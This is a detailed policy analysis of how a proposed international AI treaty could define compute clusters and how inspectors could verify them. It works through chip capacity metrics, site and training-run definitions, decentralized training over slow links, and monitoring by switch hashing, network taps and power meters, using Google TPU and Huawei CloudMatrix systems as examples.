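The change affects a pair of servers from a Huawei CloudMatrix384. Their 16 packages have 16 × 752 = 12,032 TFLOP/s, or about 12 H100-equivalents, which is under the capacity limit. But they have 16 × 128 = 2,048 GB of memory, so the revised definition covers them. A single server, with 1,024 GB, remains exempt.

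The memory limit halves the number of Ascend 910Cs that an owner could keep undeclared and leaves the number of H100s unchanged. China might object to this in negotiations, although the limit restricts some older American chips just as much. The memory limit makes less difference for fast new chips with large memories, because a few of them together exceed the capacity limit anyway.

The revised definition leaves some room for dispute about which memory counts. It refers to "accelerator memory", but MIRI explains it in terms of high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind inside the chip package. Rahman says that rendering farms would be exempt because their graphics cards use a different kind, but if all accelerator memory counted, 54 graphics cards with 24 GB each would exceed 1,280 GB. In one passage, Rahman also says that only clusters with 4,000 GB or more would have to register. That threshold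 contradicts the 1,280 GB limit recommended elsewhere in the paper and would exempt the two Huawei servers.

Neither version of the limit counts memory outside the accelerators, such as CloudMatrix384's pool of host memory, so the 1,280 GB figure understates the memory a small group could use while still connected to the rest of the supernode.

### Four-bit and eight-bit totals

The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, set its threshold at 10^20 operations per second but did not specify how many bits each number should have. Most AI chips perform more operations per second on numbers with fewer bits, so whether a cluster has to report can depend on which number format is used to measure its capacity.

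Google could truthfully report a total for its TPU 8t superpod that is above or below the threshold, depending on the arithmetic precision it used. Gupta and Mugazambi give each chip a peak of 12.6 petaflops in 4-bit arithmetic, so a superpod of 9,600 chips reaches 121 exaflops, or 1.21 × 10^20 operations per second, which is above the threshold. They also say that 4-bit arithmetic doubles the speed of the chip's main calculating unit, so the 8-bit total should be about 60 exaflops, well below the threshold.

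TPP removes this difference because it multiplies speed by bit length. For one TPU 8t chip, the 4-bit rating is 12,600 × 4 = 50,400 and the 8-bit rating is 6,300 × 8 = 50,400. Either way, the superpod has about 30,500 H100-equivalents, which is less than a third of the American threshold if the threshold is counted in 16-bit operations.

The number format can also change which of two chips looks more powerful. Lockwood lists Huawei's Ascend 950 at 2 petaflops in 4-bit arithmetic and 1 petaflop in 8-bit, both of which give a TPP of 8,000. The older 910C runs at 752 teraflops in 16-bit arithmetic, which gives a TPP of 12,032. The 950 has the higher top advertised speed, at 2 petaflops against about 1.5, but only two-thirds of the 910C's TPP.

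TPP doesn't resolve every disagreement about speed. Nvidia gives its new Rubin chip two peaks in the same 4-bit format, 50 petaflops for running models and 35 for training them, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). The chip rates as 12.6 H100-equivalents by the higher figure and 8.8 by the lower one. A treaty on training might reasonably use the training figure, but its drafters would have to specify that. The choice doesn't matter for MIRI's limit, because one Rubin package is below it and two are above it by either figure.

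### One chip or two

MIRI's draft adds up the TPP of each "chip", and the American licence form adds up the TPP of each "integrated circuit", but either term could mean a die or a package. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, explains that chipmakers cannot make a single arithmetic die much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so they put more than one in a package to increase its computing power.

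Counting dies or packages gives the same total if each count is multiplied by its own rating. A CloudMatrix384 has 768 dies at 376 TFLOP/s each, or 384 packages at 752. But someone could combine the count of one with the rating of the other. Multiplying 768 by 752 gives 583 H100-equivalents, twice the correct figure, and multiplying 384 by 376 gives 146, half of it. A whole supernode would be over MIRI's capacity limit either way, but the doubling error would also put two of its servers over the limit, at 24 H100-equivalents instead of 12.

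Nvidia has changed how it counts chips in its product names. In March 2025 it announced a rack called the Vera Rubin NVL144, named after its 144 dies. By January 2026 it had renamed the rack NVL72, after its 72 packages, to match the names of its Blackwell racks, although the number of dies had not changed. SemiAnalysis (2026) also discussed an NVL144 after Nvidia's GTC conference that year. A treaty that took the number of chips from a product's name could therefore be wrong by a factor of two.

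Counting packages seems better for a declaration than counting dies, because companies buy and install packages, and an inspector can count them without opening them. Also, not every die does AI arithmetic. The Ascend 950 has two dies that do and two that handle input and output. The treaty could list the number of arithmetic dies beside each package's rating to make clear what the rating refers to.

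### Is 16 too low?

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 H100s, about a thousand times MIRI's limit of 16. The largest training runs of 2025 used roughly 5 × 10^26 operations. At half their peak 16-bit speed, 16 H100s would need about 2,000 years for a run of that size. One could argue that 16 H100s are harmless and that a limit of 64 would be safe enough. Even if better algorithms cut the computing needed by a factor of ten, 64 H100s would take about 50 years.

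Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips to fit a much lower cap on training. Their draft bans runs above 10^24 operations, 1/500 the size of the largest runs of 2025, and requires developers to report runs above 10^22. They assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed of an H100. At that speed, 16 H100s reach 10^22 operations in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years, while 64 would reach 10^24 in six months. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the training cap. Scher and colleagues want it well below the size of current runs because they expect algorithms to get more out of each operation.

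They describe two years as "somewhat impractical", but that may be too optimistic under their own treaty. Rahman estimates how long a training run can last before a later start on better hardware, with better software and more money, would overtake it:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the annual growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At today's rates, the limit is about four and a half months. If a treaty slowed all three as much as Rahman assumes, the limit would rise to 740 days, slightly longer than the two years that 16 H100s need. The restrictions that make a treaty effective would therefore also make very long runs more worthwhile.

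This is an argument for a lower limit, and Scher and colleagues accept that 8 H100-equivalents might become necessary. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe half the draft's limit as clearly safe. But smaller groups of chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues expect that states could easily locate data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think detection may become quite difficult below 100. A lower limit would also affect more people, although 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and very few individuals own that many.

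A low limit makes most boundary disputes irrelevant for Google's and Huawei's systems. Suppose the limit were 1,000 H100-equivalents. A full TPU v4 pod would exceed it, but a CloudMatrix384 supernode, with 292, would not. Four supernodes together would exceed the limit, so the parties would again have to argue about whether the links between them made them one cluster. With a limit of 16, each supernode has to be declared whether or not it is linked to others.

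### What a total leaves out

Adding up peak speeds assumes that chips are equally useful wherever they are. By this measure, a CloudMatrix384 has the same capacity as 292 H100s in separate offices with ordinary internet connections. MIRI's definition adds up the TPP of each chip without adjusting for how the chips are connected, although it refers to "effective" computing capacity.

Rahman's simulator gives a rough estimate of the error. For a training run of 10^25 operations, hardware spread over small sites with 100-megabit connections costs about three times as much as hardware in a single cluster. Two owners with the same total capacity could therefore differ about threefold in how much training they could do. That error is tolerable in a rule for choosing which sites to inspect, since sites may range from a few dozen chips to hundreds of thousands. It would be a serious weakness in a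 cap on training cluster size, because an owner could replace separate machines with a closely connected supernode of the same capacity and still comply.

A cluster's total also depends on which chips are counted, and MIRI's test of physical location can group a very large number of them together. If ten TPU 8t superpods were in one place, the definition would treat them as one covered cluster of about 305,000 H100-equivalents, even if Google never ran a job on more than one superpod. Inspectors could check that total against the register by counting chips, but they could not determine from it whether the site was running one large training job or hundreds of small ones.

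## Defining a cluster by its site or by the job it runs

A treaty could also ignore the wiring and count all the accelerators at one site, or all those working on one training run. Regrouping chips with mirrors or software settings does not by itself change either total. Sites are fairly easy to find, but large training runs now span multiple sites. Most of the proposed agreements would limit training runs, which outsiders can hardly see.

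### What a site shows from outside

Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centres and identifies them in satellite images by their cooling units, rows of backup generators and electrical substations. Low-resolution images, which are free and frequent, show when builders clear the land and put up the buildings. Local permits often list the number and power of the diesel generators. A large site takes months or years to build, so a list of sites would stay accurate far longer than a list of slices.

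The cooling equipment also gives a rough idea of how many chips are inside, because the electricity they use turns into heat. Epoch AI calculates:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power available to the computing equipment, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lights. Dividing IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of server and network power, gives the number of chips. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated that they could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. The towers' water flow, listed in a permit, implied almost exactly the same figure.

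Most estimates are less exact. Epoch AI expects its figure for IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Google's largest site in Epoch AI's database, in Pryor, Oklahoma, has an estimated 637,000 H100-equivalents, so an error by a factor of 1.4 would equal six to eight TPU 8t superpods. Satellite images could confirm that a declared site is about the right size, but not that its owner has listed every superpod.

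Small sites are also easy to miss. On 3 December 2026, the database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, though the true share could be from 30% to 79%. The main gap Epoch AI mentions is sites below 100 megawatts. Under its power assumptions, 100 megawatts could run nearly 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell packages, about three times the number of accelerators Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

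Huawei's supernodes may be harder to locate this way than Google's superpods, partly because Chinese substations often sit inside plain rectangular buildings. In its separate dataset of GPU clusters, Epoch AI hides the names of Chinese systems and rounds their figures to one significant digit, because it worries that owners would otherwise remove public information.

### One building, one campus or a set distance

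Before anyone can declare a site, the parties have to agree on its boundaries. Researchers who count AI hardware have had to solve the same problem, and Epoch AI's staff have used three slightly different definitions.

| What they count | Edge of the site | Must a fast network join the chips? | Minimum size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI supercomputers | A "contiguous campus" | Not stated, but the system must be able to support large-scale training | 1% of the leading system's performance |
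| GPU clusters | A continuous campus "without significant physical separation" | No, but a separate field records whether the chips form a single system | 1% of the largest known cluster; 1,000 H100-equivalents for systems after 2024 |
| AI data centres | Nearby buildings, usually less than 10 km apart, with the same hardware owner or facility operator | No | No fixed limit |

The definition of an AI supercomputer comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), and the other two definitions come from Epoch AI's notes on its datasets.

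None of the three treats a single building as the boundary of a cluster. A building is the easiest unit to recognise, but an owner could stay below a size limit by building two smaller halls instead of one large one. A building-based definition would also fit Google's systems poorly, because Virgo can connect superpods in several data centres.

Defining the site as a contiguous campus avoids that problem unless a road, a river or somebody else's land divides the campus. The power supply can also be outside it. TechSpot reports that xAI installed gas turbines in Mississippi for its Colossus 2 data centre, which is across the border near Memphis, Tennessee. If the site boundary enclosed only the computing halls, inspectors might have no right to visit the turbines, which are good evidence of how many chips the halls can run.

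Defining a site by a set distance deals with scattered plots, but the definition also needs a condition about ownership. Epoch AI came across Amazon and Microsoft data centres while studying Meta's Prometheus data centre in a business park in New Albany, Ohio. A rule based on distance alone could count the three competitors' data centres as one site. Epoch AI also requires a shared hardware owner or facility operator, but this condition is loose. If four companies keep their own chips in a building run by a landlord, the building counts as one site if grouped by operator and four if grouped by owner.

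The parties would also have to settle how to measure the distance. If a company has three buildings in a row, each 8 km from the next, each neighbouring pair is within 10 km, but the outer two are 16 km apart. If a chain of short distances is enough, as it is for links in the American definitions, a long row of buildings could count as one site.

A distance rule with a condition about the owner or operator seems the most practical of the three, as long as the declaration lists every building separately. Inspectors could then check each building even if the parties disagreed about which ones belonged to the same cluster.

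Epoch AI's minimum sizes would transfer less well. The minimum of 1,000 H100-equivalents would leave out a lone CloudMatrix384, and the threshold under the 1% rule rises as the leading system grows. In March 2025, the leading system had 200,000 chips, so a new system needed about 2,000 similar chips to count. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued, a cluster that a state would have to declare this year could fall below the threshold if built next year.

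A site is also not necessarily a training system. Epoch AI notes that some owners build GPU clusters without the network that the most demanding AI work needs. Its "Single cluster?" field therefore adds a network test to the site test. Epoch AI marks the field "yes" only if a source clearly implies one campus, a high-bandwidth network and a single system. This combination is sensible for researchers who rely on public sources, but in a treaty it would bring back the argument over which links count.

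### How Google trains across sites

Google has trained single large models across more than one data centre since at least 2023. It trained Gemini Ultra on TPU v4 superpods in several data centres, according to *Gemini*. The superpods exchanged data only for data parallelism, once per training step. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the Gemini Team's report on a later generation, describes a similar run on several 8,960-chip TPU v5p pods, also in multiple data centres.

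A rule based on single buildings would split these runs into several clusters, but one based on campuses might not. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* estimates that the Gemini 2.5 run used 2 to 20 pods, and suggests that they were in two to four nearby buildings, perhaps all in New Albany. The locations are an informed guess because Google has not published them.

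Google's newer networks are also meant to cross campuses. Koley and Singh explain that electricity is much harder to move than data, so Google builds data centres where power is available and spreads AI work across them. In its "campus-as-a-computer" design, Jupiter carries the largest runs between sites, but Siman-Tov and Singh don't name a model that Google has trained this way. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis now ranks "AI supercomputers" made of several campuses, with Google's groups around Omaha and Columbus in the top two places. The Omaha group includes Council Bluffs, across the state line in Iowa.

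Much longer distances also seem feasible. Epoch AI modelled a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run on about 3.7 million Nvidia chips, spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States and joined by a 4,800 km ring of fibre. The model would have 72 trillion weights, and each training step would take about 4.8 seconds. After each step, the sites would have to exchange 1.1 petabits of weight changes. This would take 0.19 seconds at 6 petabits per second, plus 0.024 seconds for the signal to travel around the ring. Even if none of the exchange overlapped with the arithmetic, a 100-day run would take at most five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

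An average site has about 160,000 chips, so each 6-petabit connection provides about 37 Gbit/s per chip. If link speed is measured per chip, this is far below both American thresholds, and those rules would treat the run as 23 clusters. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get enough power, because a run over many sites is harder to manage and needs permits in many places.

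### Training over ordinary internet links

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that train across their own distant clusters from communities that train models over the internet. The communities cannot afford dedicated fibre, so they need methods that send much less data. Google is developing such methods too.

The best known is DiLoCo, one of the reasons for MIRI's memory limit. M groups of chips start with the same weights, θ, and each trains its own copy for H steps. If group m ends with weights θₘ, the groups then calculate their average change:

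Δ = (1/M) × [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)]

They use Δ to update the shared weights and start again. With 500 steps between exchanges, the traffic falls 500-fold. Training becomes less efficient as the number of groups grows. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), going from one group to eight has the same effect as training with a third less computing. A simple extrapolation suggests 10,000 groups would need six times as much computing as a conventional cluster to produce an equally good model.

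In the original method, every group still had to wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed the wait. The groups exchange one of 24 fragments of the weights at each step, and a central program, the "syncer", merges whatever has arrived. In tests on models of up to 9 billion weights, the method performed about as well as ordinary training.

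Google has also tried this between real sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the company trained a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions, over connections of 2–5 Gbit/s, more than 20 times faster than conventional methods would have. In a simulation with eight data centres, the new method needed 0.84 Gbit/s, while ordinary data parallelism needed 198 Gbit/s. In separate experiments, models trained with the new method averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4% for ordinary training.

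Volunteers have trained a larger model with much less bandwidth. In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), up to 20 participants at a time trained a model with 72 billion weights over the internet, each using at least eight Nvidia B200s. Compression reduced each exchange by a factor of more than 146, so participants spent only 70 seconds communicating after every 20 minutes of computing. On seven benchmarks, the model roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) instead used pipeline parallelism, with each contributor holding only one of the model's seven parts. Most of the 330 contributors had consumer graphics cards.

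The table compares these runs with INTELLECT-1, an earlier run over the internet that Lidin and colleagues use as a benchmark. Where the developers did not publish the total number of training operations, the table estimates it using the common rule of six operations per weight per token.

| Run | Weights | Participants | Training operations | Share of the largest 2025 runs | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
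| Google's 12B test | 12 billion | Four regions | Not published | Unknown | Over 20 times faster than conventional methods on the same links |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 14 | 6 × 10^22 | 1/8,000 | 82% of the time spent computing |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Up to 20 at a time | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1/1,000 | 94.5% of the time spent computing |
| Pluralis-8B (Agora) | 8.6 billion | 330 over 40 days | 2.6 × 10^22 | 1/19,000 | 63% of a conventional cluster's output for the same hardware |

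Internet training is therefore still far behind the frontier, though it is growing faster. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest internet runs were growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs. If both rates held, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will catch up this decade, mainly because volunteers would struggle to gather enough hardware.

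Google already has the hardware, so the thousandfold gap is weak evidence of what it could do with the same methods. But nobody has published a run of this kind at frontier scale, and Google has less reason than volunteers to accept the losses because it can afford faster links.

A register of sites would miss most of Agora's contributors, who had a graphics card at home. It would still cover the sites used in a large Google training run, since each would hold thousands of chips. But a limit on training at each site would fail in Google's case, because a company could split a forbidden run among several sites that each complied.

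### Why the training run fits the aim

If an agreement is meant to limit how much computing goes into a model, the most direct unit is the job: all the chips that work on one training run, for as long as they do. The total is:

training operations = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

Definitions based on site, link speed or summed capacity don't account for how long the hardware runs. Suppose the limit is 10^24 operations, as in MIRI's draft treaty, and chips achieve 30% of their peak 8-bit speed. A TPU v5p pod would reach the limit in just under five days. One CloudMatrix384 would take 67 days, and four working together would take 17. A state that declared only its hardware could truthfully make the same declaration whether a supernode's owner used it to train many small models or one forbidden model.

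The job also stays the same when the run spans several buildings or campuses, or uses a slow link. A run over 2–5 Gbit/s connections would be below MIRI's link-speed threshold, but MIRI's definition would still cover it because the chips share a workload.

### Which chips belong to a run

A job exists only while it runs, and its chips can change from hour to hour. Hardware failed several times an hour during the Gemini 2.5 run. When it did, Google's software dropped the affected slice and continued at about 97% of full speed until the slice recovered. Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested runs that started with four groups of chips and added more, up to 16, whenever spare capacity was available.

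Covenant-72B shows how much the number of participants can vary with the way they are counted. At least 70 contributed over the whole run, but at most 20 contributed to any one update, and the average per update was 16.9. A declaration could defensibly give any of these numbers. Adding up chip-hours would avoid the choice, since a chip that joined for a day would count for 24 hours.

The boundary between one run and another is also not always obvious. For the first Gemini models, a single Python program directed all the accelerators in the run, so the whole job was visible in at least one place. In Decoupled DiLoCo, each group of chips has its own control program and training loop, and the groups normally exchange data only with the syncer. An owner could describe eight such groups as eight separate runs. The syncer makes them one run, but it uses only ordinary processors, so it wouldn't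 appear in a register of accelerators.

A treaty could define a training run as all the computing that helps determine one set of weights. That definition would include every group of chips that contributed, regardless of site, supernode or chip generation. Google can now mix TPU v5p and v6e chips in one run, so inspectors could not assume that different hardware meant different jobs.

### Training that looks like answering users

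Reinforcement learning makes a training job harder to separate from other work. The model generates many answers to a problem, a program scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely. Generating answers is the same kind of computation as serving customers, and it can run on different chips and in different buildings from those used to adjust the weights.

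In INTELLECT-2, a training run that coordinated more than 800 nodes over the internet, the chips that generated answers used four times as much computing as the chips that updated the weights. A treaty that counted only the updates would therefore have missed about 80% of the computing. The two groups did not need to stay synchronized, because answers in this kind of training often come from a version of the model that is two to five updates old, which leaves time to send the new weights over a slow link.

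If a treaty counts chips that generate answers for training, inspectors have to tell them apart from chips that serve the public. The same supernode might do both in one day, and a company could later train on answers that it first produced for customers. The share of work affected is probably growing. The Gemini Team reports that it used more computing for reinforcement learning in Gemini 2.5 than in earlier models. A rule that counted every answer whose score goes into a weight update would be clear, but applying it would depend on the company's records of where the answers went.

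### Locating hardware and limiting training

MIRI reached a similar conclusion about its own draft. The draft already prohibited secret training across small groups of chips, but MIRI added its memory limit because "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable".

The other safeguards MIRI lists are tracking nearly all existing chips from the start, protecting whistleblowers, and inspecting suspicious sites. Chip tracking finds hardware regardless of the job it is running. Whistleblowers and inspections could expose the job itself, but MIRI accepts that an evader could disguise the traffic between sites. It still thinks a network of tens of thousands of groups would be highly unlikely to stay secret.

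Google and Huawei pose a different problem, because their largest sites would be on the register anyway. The site at Pryor, for example, could perform about 3 × 10^27 operations in 100 days at 30% of its peak 8-bit speed, enough for six training runs as large as the largest of 2025 or one run six times that size. The site would look the same from above in either case.

It is therefore better to define a cluster by its site when locating hardware and by its job when limiting training. A treaty could use both definitions by requiring the owner of each declared site to account for the site's chip-hours, run by run. The site's capacity would cap the total, so an owner could not hide a large run simply by leaving it out, but would also have to report its chip-hours as idle time or other work.

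## What inspectors could check on a network its owner controls

If a treaty required owners to account for every chip-hour at a site, inspectors would receive figures that the owner had compiled. They could check some of these by walking around the building. Others depend on which chips were working together at a particular time, and on Google's and Huawei's networks only the owner's software records that.

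### Five things to observe

The table runs from what changes most slowly to what changes fastest. The times are rough estimates.

| What inspectors observe | What it shows about cluster size | How quickly it can change | Who keeps the record | What an inspection could expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and racks | Total capacity on the site | Days to months | The owner; suppliers have some sales records | Number and type of chips |
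| Switches, ports and fibres | The largest group that the links could join | Hours to weeks | The owner | Network design |
| Mirror settings or software partitions | The groups in force now | Milliseconds to seconds | The owner's control software | Size and timing of each job |
| Traffic between groups | Whether groups are working together | Seconds | The owner, unless inspectors install their own devices | Model weights, training data, users' requests |
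| Power drawn | Whether chips are busy, and roughly how busy | Fractions of a second | The owner; the electricity supplier for the whole site | Timing of jobs, and possibly data |

The first row is the easiest to check. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests data centre visits should cover chip identifiers, chip models, total computing power and the records of large training runs. Harack and colleagues think inspectors who rely on their own senses are very unlikely to learn important secrets there. They would mostly notice what they had come to check, such as the hardware and the connections between machines.

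The number of chips is a bigger problem. Harack and colleagues consider it infeasible to inspect every chip often. They propose one thorough check at the start, then visits after repairs, on request and at random. Identifying a chip can be cheap, and one method they mention uses adhesive glitter and photographs. Counting racks is also simpler than counting chips. A TPU v4 pod holds its 4,096 chips in 64 racks, one for each cube, and a CloudMatrix384 has 12 compute racks with 32 packages in each. Inspectors could count all the racks and open a few at random.

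### What the ports and cables fix

In a TPU v4 pod, every cube uses two ports on every optical switch. If each switch has P ports, then:

largest pod = 64 chips × P ÷ 2

With 128 working ports on each switch, the limit is 4,096 chips. Each switch also has eight spare ports, which could serve four more cubes, so a cautious inspector would put the limit at 4,352. Inspectors would confirm the limit by counting the ports and tracing a sample of fibres from the switches to the cubes.

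The formula for a network's maximum size depends on its layout. If each pair of groups in a TPU 8i pod has one link, a group's 40 optical ports limit the pod to 41 groups, or 1,312 chips. Google announced pods with 36 groups.

For CloudMatrix384, inspectors would look at the second tier of Unified Bus switches, which has 5,376 ports. Each of the 48 nodes has 112 links to this tier, enough to fill all the ports. Once inspectors have confirmed that every port leads to one of the 48 nodes, they know that the Unified Bus has no port left for another node. They could then follow the RDMA cables out of the supernode to see which other supernodes it could exchange data with.

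These limits hold until somebody changes the hardware, so they are the most durable facts an inspector can establish about cluster size. But inspectors in the aisle could not see Google's mirror positions or Huawei's software partitions, so they could not tell which groups were in use.

### Who records the current grouping

Google keeps three records that together describe a pod's slices. The first is a database of the data centre's racks, cubes and switches, and the fibres that connect them. Zu and colleagues call it the "source of truth" for the other software. The Pod Manager, which controls the optical switches, reads this database and keeps the second record, a copy of the current connections. It identifies each optical link by its cube, dimension, position on the cube's face and direction. Borg, the scheduler, keeps the third record, which shows which job has which cubes.

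Google also has tools that compare the plan with the hardware. A program called healthd runs on every host and continuously checks each cable's connection and signal quality against the database. When a job starts, libtpunet checks the slice's shape. If a technician plugs a fibre into the wrong port, one of these programs should detect the error.

Huawei's supernode partitions exist only in management software. To learn how Huawei had divided a supernode at a given time, an inspector would have to ask for the records of MatrixResource, which chooses the nodes, and MatrixLink, which configures the links.

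Lists of slices or partitions would also show how large each job was and when it ran. An owner might be more willing to disclose this about its own jobs than about its cloud customers' jobs. Inspectors could ask for group sizes and times without the names of users or programs.

### Why the owner's records are not enough

Suppose Google declares that a pod was running 64 separate slices of 64 chips at noon. The Pod Manager's record lists the right connections, Borg's record lists 64 jobs, and healthd has reported no mismatch. These records are consistent with one another, but inspectors could not confirm from them where the mirrors were at noon, because Google wrote and runs the software that produced them all.

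To verify a fact the owner has declared, inspectors need at least one measurement of it from a tool that the owner neither made nor can alter. They can test a very long record with a modest number of these measurements, taken at times and places the owner cannot predict. Without any, even an honest owner cannot prove that its declaration is true.

Harack and colleagues describe a related difficulty. A state can show inspectors an information system and demonstrate how it works, but it also has to show that no other system matters, which usually takes an exhaustive search. Physical limits help because inspectors can search a building and count its cables.

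The problem is worse when the owner also designs the hardware. If a cloud company runs Nvidia chips, a report signed by the chip at least depends on another firm's design, whereas Google and Huawei would be vouching for their own. Baker and colleagues note that hardware security research often assumes an untrusted manufacturer, and that an untrusted designer makes verification harder, since inspectors would also have to check the design for hidden functions and confirm the stated performance. Harack and colleagues add that nobody knows how to examine an advanced chip completely without destroying it. In a treaty between the United States and China, the difference between Nvidia's chips and an owner's own would be smaller, because Chinese inspectors would probably not trust Nvidia either.

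### An independent check on the mirrors

Inspectors might be able to check the connections in Google's optical switches independently and fairly cheaply. An optical circuit switch passes data unchanged from one port to another. Inspectors could fit passive splitters, which divert a small part of the light, to the fibres on both sides of a switch. A simple device would compute a hash of each signal, a short string that is practically unique to the data and does not reveal it. Ports with matching hashes are connected, so the device could report the switch's current connections and nothing else.

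Inspectors could do this at only three of the 48 switches in a TPU v4 pod. In normal operation, the 16 switches that serve each dimension of the torus all connect the same pairs of cubes, so one switch per dimension, chosen at random, should be enough to work out which cubes form each slice. Each switch has up to 64 light paths, so inspectors would check at most 192 paths instead of 3,072. The check would not reveal slices smaller than a cube, which use only copper cables.

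This is an inference from Google's published design, and nobody seems to have tested it. The splitters would weaken the light, and Google might object that its links can't tolerate much more loss. The devices would also have to run continuously, since a pod makes many tens of thousands of switch changes a day.

The same method would not work on Huawei's supernodes because their packet switches can send packets from many groups down one cable. An instrument would have to read the packets' addresses. Huawei's published specification would help inspectors build such an instrument for its newer supernodes, but not for the more numerous older ones.

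### Measuring traffic between groups

Baker and colleagues consider placing network taps, devices that copy the data passing along a link, at two levels. Taps between individual chips would capture almost all the data the chips exchange, but they would have to handle terabytes a second on proprietary links, and fitting them would mean redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre. Taps between servers or larger groups are easier to build, because those links carry roughly 100 gigabytes a second and have more open specifications, but they capture less of the data.

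Baker and colleagues give NVLink as an example of a link that is hard to tap, and the TPU links and Unified Bus present much the same problem. A TPU v4 link carries 50 gigabytes a second in each direction, so a pod's 3,072 light paths could carry about 307 terabytes a second in total. Inspectors could store only a tiny sample of this traffic. Baker and colleagues also say that confirming from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program is an unsolved problem.

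To measure a cluster's size, inspectors only need to know which groups of chips exchange data, when, and how much. If two supernodes exchange a large amount of data every few seconds for weeks, they are probably training one model.

Inspectors may be able to use standard equipment to measure traffic on Huawei's RDMA plane, which joins supernodes, without Huawei's help in decoding it. The plane runs over Ethernet, and *The Life of a Token* (2026) explains that ordinary packet-inspection tools can often capture RoCE v2, a common form of RDMA over Ethernet, because it travels inside standard internet packets. The measured volume includes retransmissions and other overheads, so it is only a rough guide to how much data the groups needed to exchange. The measurements could also reveal confidential information, because the size of each exchange of weight changes indicates the size of the model.

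### A measuring device at the edge

The most detailed recent design for a device of this kind comes from Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Their "Secure Gateway Device" would sit on every link between an AI data centre and the outside world, and it would work as follows:

1. A packet reaches the device, which standardises the parts of its header and timing that carry no necessary information.
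2. The device computes a hash of the contents. The owner keeps the contents, and the inspectors receive only the hash.
3. An optical splitter lets the owner see everything that goes to the inspectors, so the owner can confirm that they receive nothing else.
4. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes, and the owner sends the matching data to a secure facility.
5. Computers there check that the data match the hashes and repeat the declared computation, without showing the data to the inspectors.

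As with random missile inspections, the inspectors would need to check only a small share of the records. If the owner had misreported 0.1% of them, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic passes through the device. The design also does not require a processor that both sides trust, which matters when one side makes its own chips.

At the edge of a data centre, the device would reveal little about how the owner had grouped the chips inside. But Cankaya and colleagues suggest in a footnote that operators might place part of the system lower down, "perhaps one per pod (still thousands of TPUs)". A device there would record what passed between the pod and everything else, giving inspectors independent evidence of whether several pods had trained together. Inspectors could treat each pod as one unit and rely on the port count for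 its maximum size.

Traffic volume would be a serious obstacle for Google's newest systems. The design's reference case is a single link of 100 Gbit/s. If each TPU 8t chip can send 350 Gbit/s over Virgo, the lower of the two estimates, a superpod of 9,600 chips has the capacity of 33,600 such links. The RDMA plane of a CloudMatrix384 has the capacity of 1,536, which is more manageable.

Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration version would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They defer taps on the links inside a cluster to later work.

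Network equipment could also enforce a boundary between clusters. According to Cankaya and colleagues, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers external equipment that limits bandwidth and so restricts which kinds of work the chips can do. The limit would have to be very low to keep two pods from training together, since Google has trained a model across four regions over 2–5 Gbit/s connections.

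### What power meters can add

Power meters are much simpler than network taps, and inspectors could bring their own. A meter on each rack would show when the rack's chips were busy. If power use in two pods rose and fell with the same training steps, that would suggest the pods were working on one job, but it would be weak evidence by itself.

Power data are more useful for checking whether the declared runs explain all the work done. In one of the methods that Baker and colleagues set out, inspectors count the hours during which chips were active and compare the total with:

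explained chip-hours = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × share of peak achieved)

Inspectors would find it hard to know what share of peak performance a run achieved. Across different kinds of work, the share ranges from less than 1% to about 90%. Suppose inspectors assume that a run on a full TPU v4 pod achieved 50%, when Google actually achieved 40%. Google's honest declaration would then account for only 80% of the chip-hours, and about 819 chips would appear to have done undeclared work. Inspectors could reduce this error by rerunning part of the job, but they would need TPUs to do so.

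A second method estimates the number of operations from the energy used, but this is also imprecise because the energy per operation depends on the number format, memory traffic and temperature. A third compares the pattern of power use with that expected from the declared job. In 2025, Harack and colleagues wrote that even detailed power data could not yet reliably identify what a data centre was running.

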